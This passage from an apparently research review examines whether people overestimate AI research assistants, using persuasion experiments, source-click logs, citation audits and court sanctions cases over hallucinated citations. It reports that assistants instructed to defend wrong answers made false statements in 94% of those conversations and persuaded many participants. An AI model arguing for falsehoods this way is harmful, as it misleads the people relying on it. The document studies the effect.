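None of these percentages measures an overestimation gap, because switching shows reliance rather than belief. Participants also rated how often the assistant had been wrong, from 1 ("rarely") to 7 ("very often"). In the first experiment, ratings averaged 3.0 for the helpful assistant, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the unhelpful one, so students had a fair idea of each assistant's record. Most still took the unhelpful assistant's advice on the last question. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the average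 ratings were 3.0 for the helpful assistant and 4.0 for each of the other two, so participants' opinions had shifted a little although their behaviour had not.

### Hints and human advisers

The hint gave students a supposedly correct answer without any argument. Students were much less likely to follow a hint than an assistant that argued its case, but feedback had a similar effect in both cases. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. The main statistical test, which compared odds, found no sign that a good record mattered more in conversation than with hints. Students may therefore learn how reliable an assistant is much as they would learn whether to believe a weather forecast, without forming any special bond with the assistant.

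Arguments did help students judge individual claims. Without feedback, students switched to a wrong hint about as often (32%) as to a right one (25%) in the early questions, but in conversation they switched far more often when the assistant was right. This advantage depended on how confident they already were. Across all four experiments, assistants were about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood when a participant was 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive when a participant was 50% confident. People who ask a research assistant about an unfamiliar subject are more like the participants who were 50% confident.

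The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were American adults recruited online, and all of them saw the correct answers. Over all five questions, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time, including when they had agreed from the start. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. When the adviser was GPT-5, 90% of participants switched to its answer if it had always been right before, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

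This does not mean that people would trust an AI tool more than a knowledgeable colleague, because the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge. In nearly half the conversations, they had to argue against their own original answer. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The software did not tell participants whether their adviser was human, and those with a human adviser guessed which it was no better than chance. GPT-5 therefore probably persuaded more people because it argued better.

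### Why overestimation can last

If people start out with a high opinion of an assistant and revise it only when they see errors, their opinion will stay too high wherever errors rarely come to light. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a user's initial belief $b_0$ counts for as much as $n_0$ observed answers. After learning the truth about n answers, of which k were correct, the user believes that the assistant is right with probability

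$$\frac{n_0 b_0 + k}{n_0 + n}$$

Suppose a user initially believes that the assistant is right 90% of the time, and gives this belief as much weight as 20 observed answers. The assistant is right 70% of the time, and the user asks it 100 questions.

| What the user learns | Belief afterwards | Overestimation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the 100 answers is right | 73% | +3 points |
| Whether ten of them are right | 83% | +13 points |
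| Whether ten are right, and assumes the other 90 are | 96% | +26 points |

The user in the last row becomes more confident with experience, although three of the ten answers they learned about were wrong. They treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the answers were accurate.

Much research work resembles the last two rows. A lawyer may not discover that a memo missed an important judgment until the other side cites it months later, and may never discover it if the dispute settles. Even a lost case seldom shows that the research was at fault, since cases are lost for many reasons. The searchers in the 1985 STAIRS test did not improve with practice, and they had no way to see what their searches had missed.

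People may also respond weakly to errors they do see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, participants saw an AI fail at one, three or five of ten diagrams. They could then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price to use the AI. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

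The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so going from one failure to five lowered them by six cents. If participants had taken the observed success rates at face value, the value of a chance would have fallen by 20 cents (40% of the reward). The smaller drop may be a reasonable response to only ten examples, since in the model above an initial belief with the weight of 20 answers would produce a drop of about seven cents.

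The bids also suggest that people do not always start with too much trust. After the AI had succeeded nine times in ten, a chance at 50 cents would be worth 45 cents on average if that rate held, but the average bid was 27 cents. However, a low bid does not necessarily mean a low opinion of the AI, because its success also depended on the participant's own written instructions, and some people may dislike gambling.

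### How closely the experiments resemble research work

Jones and colleagues' design made it unusually hard to learn without feedback. People normally test an adviser on subjects they know. These students could not, because the questions were counterintuitive and, in the first two experiments, half the answers chosen for the early conversations were wrong, though the students felt sure of them. Every assistant also agreed with the students equally often. A tax lawyer who tries a new tool on familiar tax questions has much better evidence about its reliability.

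Earlier research suggests that people can learn how good advice is without seeing the correct answers. Participants in a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger did so while using advice to estimate the dates of historical events. Even someone who does not know the exact year of the American constitution can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is unreliable. Errors are less obvious when there are two plausible options and a fluent argument for one of them.

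Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoyed demanding thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

The assistants also behaved differently from research tools, because their instructions allowed them to lie. They made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer. An ordinary assistant makes mistakes without trying to win an argument, so the high rates of switching may not carry over to research tools. The need for feedback probably does carry over, because it also appeared with hints, which contained no argument.

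In one respect, the experiments made learning easier than it is in practice, because four errors in a row are a very clear signal. If a tool is right 80% of the time, a user who learns whether four answers are correct has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of seeing no errors.

The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, who received no reward for being right. The adults in the fourth also learned from feedback, but that experiment had no group without feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without it comes entirely from students. Each session had only five short conversations, and participants could not look anything up. Users of a real assistant can often get feedback by checking its sources.

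### Trust over weeks and months

Programmers get feedback quickly, since bad code often fails when they run it. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They surveyed the students again after a 10-day project in which the students used Copilot to add a feature to a large program. After the lecture, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% that it had fallen. After the project, 39% said it had risen and 37% that it had fallen. More than half of those who had lost trust mentioned incorrect code.

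Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" hardly changed, going from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 out of 5, but some students' ratings rose or fell by a lot. Shah and colleagues did not measure how often Copilot was right for each student, so it is unclear whether these changes made students' opinions more or less accurate.

Trust can also recover after an initial disappointment. Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed 524 Chinese students every six months from June 2024 to December 2025. Their average trust in AI language models fell from 4.38 out of 7 to 3.96 and 3.92, then rose to 4.49, while their concern about accuracy and privacy fell steadily from 6.08 to 4.02. The students may have grown complacent, or they may have correctly judged that the models had improved. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it did not measure the models' accuracy.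 The sample was mostly women studying humanities and social sciences, and no student dropped out, which is very unusual for a survey of this kind.

It can be unclear why trust ratings stay similar from one occasion to the next. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants who trusted one AI recommendation tended to trust the next. They may have remembered how the AI had performed, or they may just tend to give high ratings.

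In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, the same group that reported the 80-point gap, recorded both belief and performance in three surveys over about six months. They report that belief exceeded performance by 34.6 points on the hardest problem, but this figure does not measure change over time. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and people joined and left between them, so a change from one survey to the next could reflect different people. The reported accuracy on the three easier problems (95.2%, 81.0% and 66.7%) fits a group of 21, while the 47.8% for the hardest fits a group of 23, so either some people skipped problems or the figures come from different surveys.

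Users' accounts suggest that many errors go unnoticed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users said they had encountered a hallucination and 14% were unsure. When asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one. At least two of those with a large drop had apparently not known that ChatGPT could hallucinate until the survey showed them an example. One of them had used it to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it.

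## Whether users open the sources an assistant cites

Users of a research assistant can check its answers for errors by opening the sources it cites, but in one small study students seldom did. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems, study the answers and judge their accuracy. The researchers did not mention the references to the students. ChatGPT had the highest rates of reference use, with students hovering over about 22% of its references and clicking on about 12%. Yet the students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when it came from Qwen, whose references the researchers had scored as the least accurate of the nine.

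A sample of 12 people can establish very little about users in general. If three of the 12 habitually checked, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such students who check would run from about 5% to 57%. Students may also have already known the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

It is also unclear whether the 12% is a share of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in a separate test of the same systems, so if the students clicked on 12% of all references, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If they instead clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, they accepted or rejected about seven out of eight answers without opening any references.

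### Clicks in ordinary searches

Browsing logs cover far more people. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on 900 American adults who agreed to share their online activity. Their logs contained nearly 69,000 searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Pew found that 58% of the adults made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*.

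People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% when there was none. This difference can't all be attributed to trust in the summary, because Google shows summaries much more often for some kinds of search than for others. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries in late 2024. Summaries appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions but only 4% of those meant to find a particular website. Someone looking for a website has to click to get there, while someone asking a question may need only a sentence, so click rates for the two kinds of search would have differed even if summaries had no effect.

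The 1% figure does not depend on that comparison, and it is low. Even if every click on an ordinary result was also an attempt to check the summary, people checked it from the same page in at most 9% of visits. The logs do not show whether the summary was right, whether the person believed it, or what the person wanted to know. They also cover quick searches on all sorts of subjects, most of which probably mattered much less than a lawyer's memo or a literature review.

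### What researchers say they do

Academic authors have more reason to check sources, since their names appear on the paper. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *GHOSTCITE* and received 94 valid responses. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17%) said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Among all respondents, 41.5% said they copied reference entries into their manuscripts without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly.

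Copying a citation entry without checking it is different from citing an unread paper, because an author may have read the paper closely and still copied the entry. Most respondents got their entries from Google Scholar, which is usually accurate. Unchecked copying does spread errors, though. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known machine-learning paper in 16 other papers, and traced it to a probable fault in the "cite" button of a conference website.

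The true rates may be higher than the survey found, because people tend to exaggerate their diligence. In the survey, 86.7% claimed to verify their references, which is hard to reconcile with the share who admitted copying them unchecked. The sample was also small and self-selected, so the 17% could easily be 10% or 27% among similar researchers.

These habits are older than AI. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Simkin and others that 80% of authors had not read the full text of the papers they cited. An author who doesn't read a paper suggested by an AI may be treating the AI much as they would treat another paper's reference list. The risk is greater with the AI, though, because the suggested paper may not exist. Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models for references on computer science topics, and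 the share that did not exist ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model. Those models mostly wrote from memory, so the figures do not apply to assistants that search.

### How often the citations fail

Assistants that search usually cite real pages, but the pages often don't support what the assistant has written. The Stanford audit of legal tools called this misgrounding. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured it in nine public systems in August 2025, using 303 questions. Some were debate questions, and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Software split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited. A language model then judged whether each source supported each statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement citing it.

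| System | Sources listed per answer | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com, deep research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 13.5 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

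A long list of sources did not indicate quality. You.com listed 57 sources per answer but left two thirds of them uncited, so a user impressed by the list could have overestimated how many sources the answer cited.

The figures are rough, because the language model's verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human annotators on 100 test cases (a correlation of 0.62). The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in one place and 50.3% in another. The last column is especially doubtful. Perplexity's answers had about seven relevant statements each, so if 97.5% of these lacked support, the average answer had almost no supported ones. Yet each answer had about six citations, 58% of which were supposedly accurate. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the software classed as irrelevant.

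The products have changed since then, but newer tests suggest that the problem persists. Romanov and colleagues tested deep-research agents in 2026 and found that most invented no citations. But Hirsch and colleagues found that faulty citations made up most of the errors they traced to the last stage of AI-Q. Confirming that a source exists is therefore a weak check.

Opening a few sources would often reveal a failed citation. If failures were independent, a user who opened three random citations in a GPT-5 deep-research report would have about an even chance of finding at least one that failed (1 − 0.791³). For Gemini, the chance would be 87%. But if a fifth of citations fail, a user who opens one source per hundred answers, roughly the rate in the Google logs, will find a failed citation only about once in 500 answers. Users who check this rarely get almost no feedback, so they have little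 chance to correct their opinion of the assistant.

### Changing the citations

Li and Aral tested whether citations affect belief, which logs and audits can't show, in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with clickable references, and others saw the same text without them. They rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the five ratings to measure trust.

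References raised trust by 0.09 points, a statistically significant but small effect equal to about 1.5% of the scale's range. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI listed measures against *deflation*, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Even though the answer was wrong, participants who saw it with its references trusted it significantly more than those who saw it without them.

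For seven of the nine questions, the researchers also prepared a second version of the answer with one bad reference. The link was broken in five of these versions and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the reference group saw three of the altered answers, chosen at random. Participants trusted them 0.02 points less than the answers with valid references, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid.

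This conclusion goes a little too far, because the altered answers still had their other, valid references. Participants may also not have reacted because they didn't open the bad link. The 785 people in the group saw 2,355 altered answers between them. If they had clicked on sources as rarely as the Google users in the Pew logs, they would have opened a source in only about 24 of these answers, and not always the bad one. Even if everyone who opened the bad link had lowered their rating by three points, the average rating would have dropped by no more than 0.03 points.

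The experiment recorded all clicks on a page, including those needed to give the ratings, but not who opened which link. The group with references averaged 0.33 more clicks per page than the group without them. These extra clicks are weak evidence that users checked the sources, because some groups that had no links differed from one another by more than that.

Another part of the experiment suggests that people care about support when they can see it without clicking. Some participants saw answers with statements highlighted in green where Google had supposedly found similar content, and in orange where it had found conflicting content or none. When the researchers removed the green and left only the orange, trust fell by 0.34 points, about 16 times the estimated effect of a bad link. The most likely explanation for the weak response to bad links is therefore that few people opened them.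 Prior knowledge may also have played a part, because the answer's wording was the same with good and bad links, and participants who already knew the answer was right had no reason to doubt it because of a bad link.

### Preferring answers with more citations

In an early audit of AI search engines, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that the answers people rated as more useful tended to have less reliable citations. One possible reason is that answers that stay close to their sources are easier to cite correctly but may address the question less directly.

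Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied people's preferences on a much larger scale. Visitors to a public website asked whatever they liked, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search and could vote for the one they preferred. The site collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. The researchers modelled the probability that a user would prefer answer A to answer B as

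$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}}$$

Here s is the general strength of each system, d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is the weight of that feature. The researchers standardised the differences, so β measures the effect of a difference of one standard deviation. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so if two systems were equally strong, the answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the time.

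For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Voters apparently gave answers almost as much credit for irrelevant citations (a weight of 0.27) as for supporting ones (0.29). Both weights correspond to a win rate of about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations, so they do not prove that adding irrelevant citations would win an answer more votes. Answers with many citations may have been better in other ways, and voters also liked longer answers. A vote also doesn't show how much the voter believes an answer, since someone who plans to read further may prefer the one with more links while doubting both equally. Still, if voters had regularly opened the pages and cared about what they found, the two weights should have been further apart.

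### Trust in an unchecked literature review

Checking is part of the method of a systematic literature review. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, an assistant that drafts the research questions, writes the search queries, analyses the papers and produces a report. It stops at three points, where the user has to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and accept the final report. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes in late 2025 and then filled in a questionnaire.

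The 63 respondents rated how much they trusted the tool's summaries and reports without human checking. The average was 3.02 out of 5, the lowest for any positively worded question. But 22 respondents (35%) chose 4 or 5, and those who expected the tool to save them more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more (a correlation of 0.30).

After a quarter of an hour, a third of users gave ratings suggesting they were ready to trust an unchecked review. The study can't show whether they were wrong, because Islam and colleagues did not measure the quality of the reports or how many relevant papers the system found. The word "additional" is also ambiguous, since some participants may have meant that they would trust a report after the three required approvals. The researchers do not take the ratings as evidence that these people would skip checks.

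The approvals also show why a log of user actions can mislead. A single confirmation is enough to pass each of CoSLR's three points, so the record can look the same whether a user read every source or none.

### What an unopened link can mean

The main reason to read low click rates as overtrust is that citations often fail. If between a fifth and two thirds of citations fail, and people open a source after one answer in a hundred, they are unlikely to be checking in proportion to the risk. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study only had to judge whether the answers were accurate, and they had the references in front of them. Participants in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues accepted over half of the wrong answers, even though they had links to open.

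Users would be foolish to check every source. A statement can be true even when its citation fails, and a person who knows the subject can often recognise a correct answer without help. For a question about a film's release date, even a wrong answer may do no harm. Experts also check selectively. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The interviewees considered citations important but less urgent than other parts of a paper, so they picked a few to verify. Their decision to leave the rest unchecked does not show that they believed all of those citations were correct.

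Selective checking works only if people can tell which citations need it, and AI assistants make this hard. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 15 researchers think aloud while they explored literature with Elicit and Research Rabbit. The researchers struggled to trace where the content had come from, and the output's confident tone made it harder for them to see which parts needed the most scrutiny. Every claim in an AI's answer may sound equally sure, so readers can't look for the ones that sound too strong, as a peer reviewer would.

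A low click rate can also reflect carelessness rather than overtrust. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41% of AI users said they encountered invented citations often or very often. Some people who cite AI-suggested papers unread may therefore know the risk and take it anyway because they are short of time or expect no one to notice, in which case correcting their beliefs would not change their behaviour.

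### Telling overtrust from a sensible saving

Whether an unopened link reveals anything about belief depends on the stakes. Checking pays when the chance of an error (1 − p) times the loss it would cause (L) exceeds the cost of checking (c). If a user follows this rule and doesn't check, then

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose checking an answer takes time worth $1 and always catches an error, and 20% of the answers are wrong. One user correctly believes that each answer has an 80% chance of being right, while another believes the chance is 99%. The table shows how much each would expect to lose by not checking.

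| Cost of an error | User who believes 80% | User who believes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.40, so does not check | $0.02, so does not check |
| $50 | $10, so checks | $0.50, so does not check |
| $500 | $100, so checks | $5, so checks |

The two users behave differently only on the $50 question. At $2, neither checks, so an observer can infer only that each thinks the answer is at least 50% likely to be right. At $500, both check, although one overestimates the assistant by 19 percentage points. A study of checking therefore needs to record the stakes and preferably vary them, for instance by paying different amounts for correct answers. The Google logs mix stakes of every size, and the studies by Ouyang and Narechania and by Li and Aral did not vary the stakes.

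Researchers also need to know what participants believed before they saw the assistant's answer. Asking participants for their own answer and a confidence rating first lets researchers separate people who ignored a source because they already knew the answer from people who ignored it without knowing. After participants have read the assistant's answer, but before they can open its sources, researchers should ask how likely it is to be right. A user with $50 at stake who says 80% and still doesn't check is careless, or finds checking more work than the researchers assumed, while one who says 99% overestimates the assistant.

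Researchers can measure what users miss by planting errors in the assistant's answers. The planted error should be a false statement that cites a genuine page contradicting it, so that anyone who reads the page can find the mistake. A broken link is less informative because the statement it supports may still be true. Errors should be about as common as they are in real use. If half the answers are wrong, participants may notice and become unusually careful.

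Researchers need to record which links a participant opens and for how long, since glancing at a page's title is a much weaker check than reading the relevant passage. They should also record other ways of checking, such as a fresh search. A participant may open a source only to read more about the subject, so researchers also need to see whether the participant's answer or confidence rating changes afterwards.

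Such a study would have to be large. If participants opened sources after only 1% of answers, researchers would need about 5,000 answers to observe 50 openings. If only a fifth of the answers contained a planted error, they would need about 25,000 to observe 50 openings on answers with errors. These numbers should be lower if errors cost participants money, unless participants still open sources just as rarely.

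## Court filings and trust surveys as evidence

Court records describe people who had a lot at stake, did not check what an AI program told them and then had to explain themselves to a judge. Writers on AI often cite these cases, along with surveys in which people say they trust AI, as proof that users overestimate its reliability. Both kinds of evidence come from real life, unlike the experiments, but neither compares how much users believed particular answers with how accurate those answers were.

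### What the lawyers said they had believed

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal cases to answer this, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to them, so he used ChatGPT. At the time, ChatGPT did not search anything. It made up cases that supported his argument, and he cited at least six that did not exist. According to Judge Castel's sanctions ruling of June 2023, Schwartz said he had "falsely assumed" that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" and thought it "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

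If Schwartz was telling the truth, he thought there was almost no chance that ChatGPT would invent a case, and so grossly overestimated its reliability. But he had reasons to doubt it well before he admitted the problem. He could not find the full text of one case, *Varghese*, and told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. In March 2023 Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not locate most of his cases, and in April the court demanded copies. Schwartz claimed that until May he could not imagine that ChatGPT had invented several cases. Castel rejected this claim and found that he had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had also given two accounts of asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. He first said that its answer had reassured him, and later that the same answer had confirmed his suspicions.

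Schwartz's testimony is weak evidence of what he believed, especially after March, because an honest mistake was his best defence. He probably did think the cases were real when he first cited them, since he had little to gain from citing invented cases that his opponents were sure to look up. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, made a different mistake by relying on Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. LoDuca read the filing for style and looked up none of the cases.

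Misplaced trust in a colleague also contributed to the errors in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California. A lawyer for Jackie Lacey used AI to outline a brief. According to the ABA Journal, he named the programs as Google Gemini and two Thomson Reuters legal products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. He sent the outline to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them he had used AI, and they worked it into the brief. According to the order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

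The associate who drafted the brief had checked the cases he found himself on Westlaw, but not the ones in the outline. He explained in a sworn statement that he had believed that these were accurate and that somebody had already checked them. He didn't know that anyone had used AI, so he overestimated his colleague's work rather than the AI. The lawyer who had used it may well have trusted it too much, but the order does not record what he thought of its accuracy. The order also does not attribute the errors to any one of the three programs, so we can't tell from this case whether the legal products did better or worse than Gemini.

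Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge serving as special master in the dispute, wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities the brief cited. He looked up the decisions to learn more and found that they did not exist. He had nearly included the false material in one of his own orders. Knowing the law would not have helped him much, because the false citations described it more or less correctly. When he asked the lawyers about two of the cases, they removed those two and returned the brief with about half a dozen errors still in it. A K&L Gates partner later stated that he had been confident the problem was limited to those two cases. The two firms had to pay $31,100.

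### Real cases, false quotations

In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief apparently prepared after August 2025. The only AI tool involved was Westlaw's CoCounsel, a specialist product. The brief cited real cases but, according to the passages of the opinion that LLRX quotes, contained false quotations and misleading arguments. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* as an example of hallucination by a system that uses retrieval.

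Looking up the case names would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata*, but finding the errors in *Farris* required comparing the quotations with the opinions. The court faulted the lawyer in *Farris* for leaving supervision of the AI's work to "staff", which could mean that he trusted the product, trusted the staff or gave the matter no thought. The tests of legal tools had already found answers that cite real sources for things they do not say, and *Farris* confirms that such errors get into court filings, though one case can't show how often.

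### What the Charlotin database counts

The usual source for how often this happens is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. He started it in spring 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for the courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough for inclusion, though he makes some exceptions where a decision discusses alleged AI use without confirming it. He does not try to track all false citations or all use of AI in court. Because the database counts decisions, *Mata* is one case, although its entry lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation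 and seven misrepresented cases.

Some entries have little to do with overestimating AI. In 2023, for example, a Brazilian court fined a lawyer who had attached a fable, co-written with ChatGPT, to an electoral filing. This abused the court's time, but the lawyer presumably knew the text was fictional.

The database also contains little information about which programs people had trusted. An analysis of incidents up to December 2025, published by Social Science Space, found that most entries did not identify the model, though the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools were among those named. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. If so, most cases involve general chatbots rather than the research products that lawyers pay for.

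In 2026 the number of new cases began to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI. By contrast, *Who Checks the Citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), describes the number of affected filings as growing steadily and the models as no longer consistently improving. This is the study of eight generations of ChatGPT models that Demir cites. In the legal documents the models drafted, the share of false citations fell from about 25% in the early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so later models may still explain a decline in 2026.

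Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and gained 879 over the next six months. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, and decisions were spread evenly within each quarter, only about 700 of the new entries date from after 17 May. The other 180 or so were older decisions he had not found by then. The most recent quarters are therefore probably the least complete.

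### Why the count gives no rate

To turn the count into an error rate, a researcher would need two more numbers. Let N be the number of filings prepared with AI, h the share of them that contain false material, and d the share of those false filings that a court notices and discusses in a decision that reaches the database. If each such filing leads to one decision, then

$$\text{count} = N \times h \times d \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{\text{count}}{N \times d}$$

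Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390 cases. Because nobody knows N or d, the table shows what that total would imply under four invented assumptions.

| Filings prepared with AI | Half of the false ones reach the database | One in twenty reaches the database |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8% contain false material | 28% |
| 10 million | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest. The upper figure for N is not absurd, because one case can involve many filings and Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, put the number of civil cases in American state courts at about 20 million a year.

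Charlotin's remarks show that whether the number of cases seems large depends on what it is compared with. In July 2025, when he had found 206 cases, he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). In November 2026, when he had found 2,334, he told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may have been right both times, if he had missed a great many cases and the total is still small compared with all the filings that people prepare with AI.

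The missing denominator also makes it hard to compare groups. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases in the database involve people representing themselves. These people might trust AI more than lawyers do, but there are also many of them. About three quarters of the state cases that Lou and Shin describe have at least one party without a lawyer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64% of his British entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers, but he warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. His total of 100 includes suspected and disputed cases.

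Trends are slightly easier to interpret. Hicks cites a survey that found the share of summer associates (law students working at firms) using AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. If the use of AI in filings grew similarly while the number of cases fell, the share of AI-assisted filings with false material probably fell too. Alternatively, courts may have noticed fewer of the errors or stopped writing about them, which could happen if false quotations replaced invented cases.

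Even if the error rate were known, the database would not show what users believed, because it includes only people whose filings went wrong. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each think their AI-assisted brief has a 99% chance of having no false citations, and 990 of the briefs have none. Their overestimation gap is zero. If courts catch the other ten, those lawyers can all truthfully say they were almost certain their citations were real, and a reader who sees only their cases could wrongly conclude that lawyers trust AI far too much.

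Other filers may never have thought the AI was reliable. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for not checking. If those lawyers knew the risk, they were careless but did not overestimate the AI's reliability. People without lawyers are more likely to overestimate it, since courts have found that many of them do not know AI can invent cases. But they also tend to lack access to the commercial databases that would expose an invented case, so even those who have doubts may be unable to check.

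### Finding false citations automatically

If software could find false citations, researchers could run it on a random sample of filings and would no longer depend on what judges happen to notice. Liu and colleagues tested how close current systems are to this. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements about court decisions written by language models, most of them wrong. Of the 4,499 citations in the full set, 1,107 had an error of one of five kinds:

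- The case does not exist.
- The name belongs to one case and the reference to another.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation changes a word or two.
- The case does not support the statement.

The systems had to mark the false passages in a test set of 390 excerpts. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, found 84.4% of them, but only 40.8% of the passages it marked were false. Claude Code, a commercial agent running the model Opus 4.8, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of the passages it marked were false. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones would probably do better.

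GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the commercial publishers' page numbers that lawyers cite. Missing documents also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, did not find. GPT-5 wrongly marked a quarter of these as false, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash marked about two thirds.

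False alarms would be a much bigger problem in real filings, where errors are presumably rarer. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were false. If each marked passage corresponds to one citation, Claude Code's results imply that it wrongly marked about 6% of the correct ones. If 1% of the citations in real filings were false, then out of 10,000 citations, Claude Code would find about 63 of the 100 false ones and wrongly mark about 640 others, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right. A person would have to check every warning before the result could be used as an error rate.

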